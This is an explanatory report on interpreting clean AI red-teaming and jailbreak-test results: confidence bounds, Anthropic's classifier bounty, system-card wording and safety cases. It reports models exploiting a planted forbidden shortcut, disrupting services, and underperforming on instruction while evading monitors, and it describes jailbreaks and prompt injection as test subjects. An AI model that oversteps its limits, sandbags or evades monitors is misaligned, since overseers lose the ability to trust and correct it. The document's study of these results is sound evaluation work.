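5. Add the population. Professional attacks give little idea of how often ordinary customers cause a leak. The airline therefore runs a second test of 2,000 conversations, each starting with a real message from a different customer, picked at random from September's traffic. Another model then plays the customer. The test records no leaks.
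6. Account for the scorer. A program checks the replies for passenger data. It caught 45 of 50 planted leaks, so its true detection rate could be as low as 78%. With half of the 5% error allowance for this uncertainty and half for the 2,000 conversations, the upper limit on the leak rate is 0.24%. A perfect scorer would have given 0.15%.

The report could then read:

> In October 2026, a red team tested version 4.2 of the booking assistant with its production instructions and filter. Eight experienced contractors each spent ten hours trying to obtain another passenger's passport number or itinerary, in English conversations of up to 20 turns. None succeeded. With 95% confidence, a ninth contractor from the same pool would have at most a 31% chance of success. The team recorded no leaks in 2,000 simulated conversations based on a random sample of September's customers. With 95% confidence,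 at most 0.24% of such conversations end in a leak, allowing for leaks that the scoring program misses. In three of the contractors' conversations, the assistant confirmed that a named person was on a flight, which the team did not count as a leak.

This claim is much less reassuring than the original sentence. If the airline handles 300,000 conversations a month, a rate of 0.24% means about 700 leaks a month. The claim doesn't cover version 4.3, other languages, or an attacker who has a month to try. To bring the 31% down to 5%, the airline would need 59 contractors to try and all of them to fail. It could learn more from the eight it has by also having them attack a version known to leak, to see how often they succeed.

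### Claims by sample size

An earlier section gave Kaur's figures for how many trials a clean test needs to support each claim. The table below uses those figures to show what a developer may claim after a clean test of a given size. Its last three columns show how far the result shifts the odds from the stated violation rate towards half that rate, using Kaur's steps of 2, 10 and 100 to 1. "Limit only" means the shift is smaller than 2 to 1, so the developer may report the upper limit and nothing stronger.

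| Clean trials | 95% upper limit | 1% against 0.5% | 0.1% against 0.05% | 0.01% against 0.005% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 2 to 1 | Limit only | Limit only |
| 520 | 0.57% | 10 to 1 | Limit only | Limit only |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 100 to 1 | 2 to 1 | Limit only |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 100 to 1 | 100 to 1 | Limit only |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 100 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 100 to 1 |

The eight public test suites that Kaur examined have between 250 and 2,100 items, so they fall in the first three rows. If a model produces no harmful outputs on AdvBench, a developer worried about a rate of 1 in 10,000 can still report only the upper limit for 520 prompts. Kaur wants the report to print that number instead of "no harmful outputs observed".

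The "10 to 1" in the second row is easy to oversell because it only favours a rate of 0.5% over a rate of 1%, and a model that misbehaves on one prompt in 200 may still be unacceptable.

Kaur also proposes a 22-field reporting template for developers to complete for each category of harm. The fields include the counts, the trial unit, the number of replies per prompt, the similarity between trials, and the red team's success rates against models known to be unsafe and models known to be acceptable. Kaur writes that laboratories already hold all the data they need for this. That seems optimistic, since Kaur says elsewhere that the success rate against acceptable models is hard to estimate.

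Current practice is far from the template. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about leading models, Kaur found only one result that gave exact counts of both harmful outputs and trials. This is probably the Claude 2 result discussed earlier, four prompts out of 328. None of the nine gave the information about similarity between trials that a reader needs to correct for clustering.

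### A clean bounty and a later break

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that block harmful requests and replies. Developers train them on examples that a model writes from a list of allowed and forbidden content. In 2024 and 2025, Anthropic twice invited outsiders to attack this kind of defence. Participants looked for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets detailed answers to every question on a list of forbidden ones, and found one only in the second test.

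| | Bug bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| System | Prototype filters | Updated filters |
| Participants | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated effort | Over 3,000 hours | About 3,700 hours |
| Duration | Two months | One week in February 2025 |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
| Universal jailbreaks found | 0 | 1 |

The second result doesn't refute the first, because the systems and the questions were different. The prototype refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of computing power, so Anthropic changed it before the demonstration.

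The two results could both occur even if the systems were equally hard to break. Suppose universal jailbreaks turn up at random, on average once in 3,700 hours of effort. Then 3,000 hours would turn up none 44% of the time. By the rule of three, finding none in 3,000 hours rules out only rates above about one per 1,000 hours. Both calculations assume a constant rate, which is doubtful here. A report written after the first five days of the demonstration would have recorded nobody passing all eight questions, but four participants did so in the last two days.

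The number of failures also depends on how a report defines failure. Four participants passed all eight questions. Anthropic credited one with a universal jailbreak and called another borderline, while the other two used techniques that didn't meet the contest's criteria. A report could therefore give one, two or four failures, or 339 if it counted everyone who passed the first question. When the demonstration opened, the programmer Simon Willison objected to Anthropic's choice of goal, arguing that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. Anthropic's definition makes sense if building a weapon takes many detailed answers, but readers can't judge that unless the report states the definition alongside the result.

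Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier for attackers than real life in two ways. An automatic grader told participants immediately whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week instead of fixing weaknesses as they appeared. But a real attacker can spend more than a week and has no reason to report a success.

### How developers word clean results

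Developers usually report their tests in a system card, a long document that they publish with a new model. Anthropic and OpenAI each published one in early September 2026, and the two companies treat clean results differently.

Anthropic writes that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Claude Fable 5.1. A critical jailbreak has to be easy to find, easy to turn into an attack and useful for many different hacking tasks, on a model that gives attackers a large advantage. The statement doesn't rule out less severe jailbreaks, and Anthropic adds that it doesn't expect its filters to be perfect.

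The card applies the same sentence to the previous model, Claude Fable 5. When Anthropic released that model in June, it reported internal and external red teaming of the safeguards against hacking. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that someone then found a jailbreak that prompted the US government to impose export controls. Evidently a jailbreak can prompt export controls without being "critical" in Anthropic's sense. The model came back with a new filter that blocks this technique "in over 99% of cases". That figure applies to one known technique, so it does not bound the next one's success rate.

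Behind the summary sentence, the card gives results from three outside firms:

- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a security flaw) from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, its testers did get one by combining Fable 5.1's output with the work of a less capable model. Anthropic expects that such models could do about as well unaided.
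- 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon.
- Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful queries and 100 dual-use ones, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. The attacker got useful information for none of the harmful queries and two of the others.

Gray Swan's result is the easiest to turn into a bound. If the 100 harmful queries were independent, this attacker would succeed on at most 3% of similar queries, with 95% confidence. Treating each of Trajectory Labs' 6,500 requests as an independent trial would give a bound of 0.05%, but its testers refined their attempts by hand, so the number of independent trials was much smaller.

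OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking exercises and planted a forbidden shortcut in the surrounding infrastructure. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI writes that Astra's result doesn't show that it would respect every limit on its authority in real use, since the test covered only two planted services and one unusual kind of task. OpenAI expanded its discussion of such limitations six days after publishing the card.

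Another result in the card shows why the warning is necessary. In simulated office work, Astra disrupted a service in 0.0% of runs. When OpenAI added its default policy for users, which tells the model when to ask for their approval, the figure was 0.3%. The policy may have caused the disruptions, but more likely the true rate was above zero even without it. The table gives percentages without the number of runs, so a reader can't calculate an upper limit on the true rate from the 0.0%.

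Both companies use other safeguards in addition to testing. Anthropic has separate programs screen Fable 5.1's traffic, and on most interfaces an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the requests those programs flag as hacking. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no more help than the older model does. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of its November models, likewise says that safeguards for cybersecurity and biology allow the company to offer Fable to everyone. OpenAI combines the model's own refusals with classifiers, live monitoring, and later detection of abuse.

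OpenAI's jailbreak tests deliberately leave out the extra layers of protection, while the outside firms that tested Anthropic's model attacked it with its safeguards on. Comparing the two companies' figures would therefore mean comparing an unprotected model with a protected one.

### The dispute over red teaming's value

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates rarely support comparisons between systems, even within a single study. A valid comparison needs two quantities worth comparing and accurate measurements of both. If the two-year survival rate on a new drug is higher than the three-year rate on an old one, that doesn't show the new drug is better. The jailbreak comparison described earlier has the same flaw, because it compares a single try with the best of 392.

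The choice of prompts can also bias a comparison. OpenAI's card describes a fixed set of jailbreak prompts that automated attackers wrote to defeat its earlier models, so OpenAI notes that those models' low scores are expected. A new model would tend to look better on such prompts even if it were no safer overall. In a separate announcement, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If those tests used prompts of this kind, part of the gap comes from how OpenAI chose them.

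Testers can avoid this by fixing the goals, the scorer and the number of attempts in advance and running fresh attacks against each model. They would also need more prompts than most suites contain. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the violation rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,700 prompts per model. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 23%. So a test can be large enough to put a useful limit on one model's violation rate but too small to show that the model is safer than the previous one.

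Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, come close to a more sweeping criticism, that red teaming is mostly for show. They argue that people accept companies' safety claims because of the visible routine of training and testing, not because the methods can achieve the safety claimed. Like Dijkstra, they argue that testing can't cover every case, so any estimate of reliability depends on an assumption about the untested cases. They also note that "red teaming" has no fixed meaning, so a company can use the term for almost any adversarial test.

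This shows that red teaming can't guarantee safety, which few red teamers would dispute, but not that the results are worthless. In its demonstration, Anthropic paid $55,000 in prizes and admitted that someone had beaten its filters, and the attacks gave it data for improving them. But the criticism is fair whenever no result would have changed the decision to release. A developer can answer it by announcing beforehand which results would delay the release. Kaur recommends registering such criteria publicly, and OpenAI says it now has alignment tests that can block internal use of a model.

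Others see red teaming as a way to find faults rather than certify a system, which is closer to its origins. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues trace it to military war games, in which a red team played the enemy to expose weaknesses in a plan, and then to simulated break-ins at computer networks. They also found that practitioners' academic backgrounds influence whether they treat red teaming as exploration or as classification. A tester who is exploring should follow hunches and drop whatever isn't working. The results then can't serve as a statistical sample, but the faults found are still worth repairing.

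A developer who cites a clean campaign as a reason to release a model is using it as a certificate, even if the testers didn't intend it as one. It's better to separate exploration from measurement. The red team explores first, and the developer fixes what it finds. The developer then freezes the system, and other testers measure it with inputs the engineers haven't seen.

Kaur's view that tests are informative within calculable limits is the most useful of these for a report writer because it provides something definite to claim. But the calculation needs an assumed violation rate, and Kaur concedes that published estimates for leading models are scarce. The calculation also treats the rate as an average over some distribution of inputs or campaigns, but a determined attacker doesn't choose prompts at random.

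### Attackers choose their inputs

Let $q(x)$ be the probability that input $x$ leads to a violation. A random test estimates the average under its sampling law $Q$,

$$p = \sum_x Q(x)\,q(x),$$

whereas an attacker who knows the worst input succeeds with probability $\max_x q(x)$.

Suppose two chatbots have the same average violation rate of 1 in 10,000. The first produces a violation about once in 10,000 tries on every prompt. The second always produces one on 1 prompt in 10,000 and never on the others. A test of 520 random prompts has a 95% chance of finding no violations in either chatbot, and ordinary users would see about the same number from both. But an attacker needs about 10,000 tries for each violation from the first chatbot. With the second, the attacker only has to find a bad prompt once and can then reuse or publish it.

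Anthropic's automated test of its updated filters produced an average of this kind. With the filters, 4.4% of 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts succeeded, compared with 86% without them. This shows that the filters block most known types of attack. Anthropic couldn't have predicted from this result that participants in the demonstration would need six days to get through all eight questions.

One of OpenAI's jailbreak tests comes closer to an attacker's situation by giving a simulated attacker $n$ attempts and passing the model only if it resists all of them. Gray Swan also considered repeated attempts when it tested whether malicious instructions hidden in documents or web pages could take control of Astra. It estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5% of cases, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would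 have about a 0.6% chance. A developer could truthfully quote either 0.6% or 8.5%, but 8.5% is the relevant figure for an attacker who can try 15 times.

Even this doesn't show what an attacker could do with 1,000 attempts. If each attempt has an independent 0.6% chance of success, at least one will almost certainly succeed. If instead 8.5% of the scenarios fail every time and the rest never do, further attempts won't make any more scenarios fail. The developer has to test with more attempts to find out.

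A report should state what attackers of a given skill achieved with a given amount of time and access. In Anthropic's demonstration, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours to produce one universal jailbreak. That is a lot of work, but only the first attacker has to do it. Once someone publishes the technique, others can copy it in minutes, so safety also depends on how quickly the developer notices and responds.

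### A clean result in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides the conclusion into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. A test that finds no failures can support one of these claims, but the others need evidence of their own.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses this structure to assess the danger that a model might act against its developers' intentions. Of the report's eight main claims, Anthropic's alignment tests directly support one part of the third, which is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that has gone unnoticed. Other claims concern the models' ability to act covertly, the safeguards that would limit the damage, and whether Anthropic has considered the right threats. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic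 believes.

In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low". It thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating, but incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Its decision shows that evidence from outside the planned tests can weaken a safety case.

For the booking assistant, the airline might argue as follows:

1. The airline has identified the ways in which a leak could seriously harm a passenger.
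2. The passenger database returns only the logged-in customer's own records, whatever the assistant asks for.
3. Leaks by other routes, such as staff notes in the assistant's instructions, occur in at most 0.24% of ordinary conversations.
4. Customers use the version that the red team tested, and it behaves with them as it did in the test.
5. If an attacker finds a leak, staff will notice and shut down the assistant within an hour.

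The clean result supports only the third premise. The second premise offers more protection against a determined attacker because it holds for every prompt, including untested ones. Engineers can support it by inspecting the database's access rules, which are far simpler than the language model. The airline also has to decide whether the remaining harm is acceptable. If a leaked staff note could endanger a passenger, even 0.24% may be far too high.

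The 95% confidence in the third premise doesn't carry over to the conclusion. If each of the five premises were 95% likely to be true, the probability that all five are true would be about 77% if they were independent, and could be as low as 75% otherwise.

Claims about layered safeguards need similar care. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests and a filter catches 99% of harmful replies. If their failures are independent, 1 harmful request in 10,000 gets through. But an input that gets past the model may also be more likely to get past the filter. If the filter misses half of the harmful replies the model gives, 1 request in 200 gets through. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals on biological topics separately from its filters to make their failures less closely related, but an attacker will look for inputs that defeat both.

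Some premises are hard to support at all. A safety case that relies on capability tests has to assume that the model tried its best. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on such tests without getting caught, its monitors usually missed the underperformance. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that attempted this. A safety case would therefore need some reason other than monitoring results to believe that Astra doesn't underperform on its own, though the experiment doesn't show that it does.

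Kaur suggests checking the whole argument by working out the largest factor by which each piece of evidence could shift the odds. If the confidence claimed is more than all the evidence together could justify, the argument is unsound. So far, Kaur has fully worked out these maximum factors only for clean benchmark results, and doubts whether the check would work for real safety cases, which mix statistics with expert judgement.
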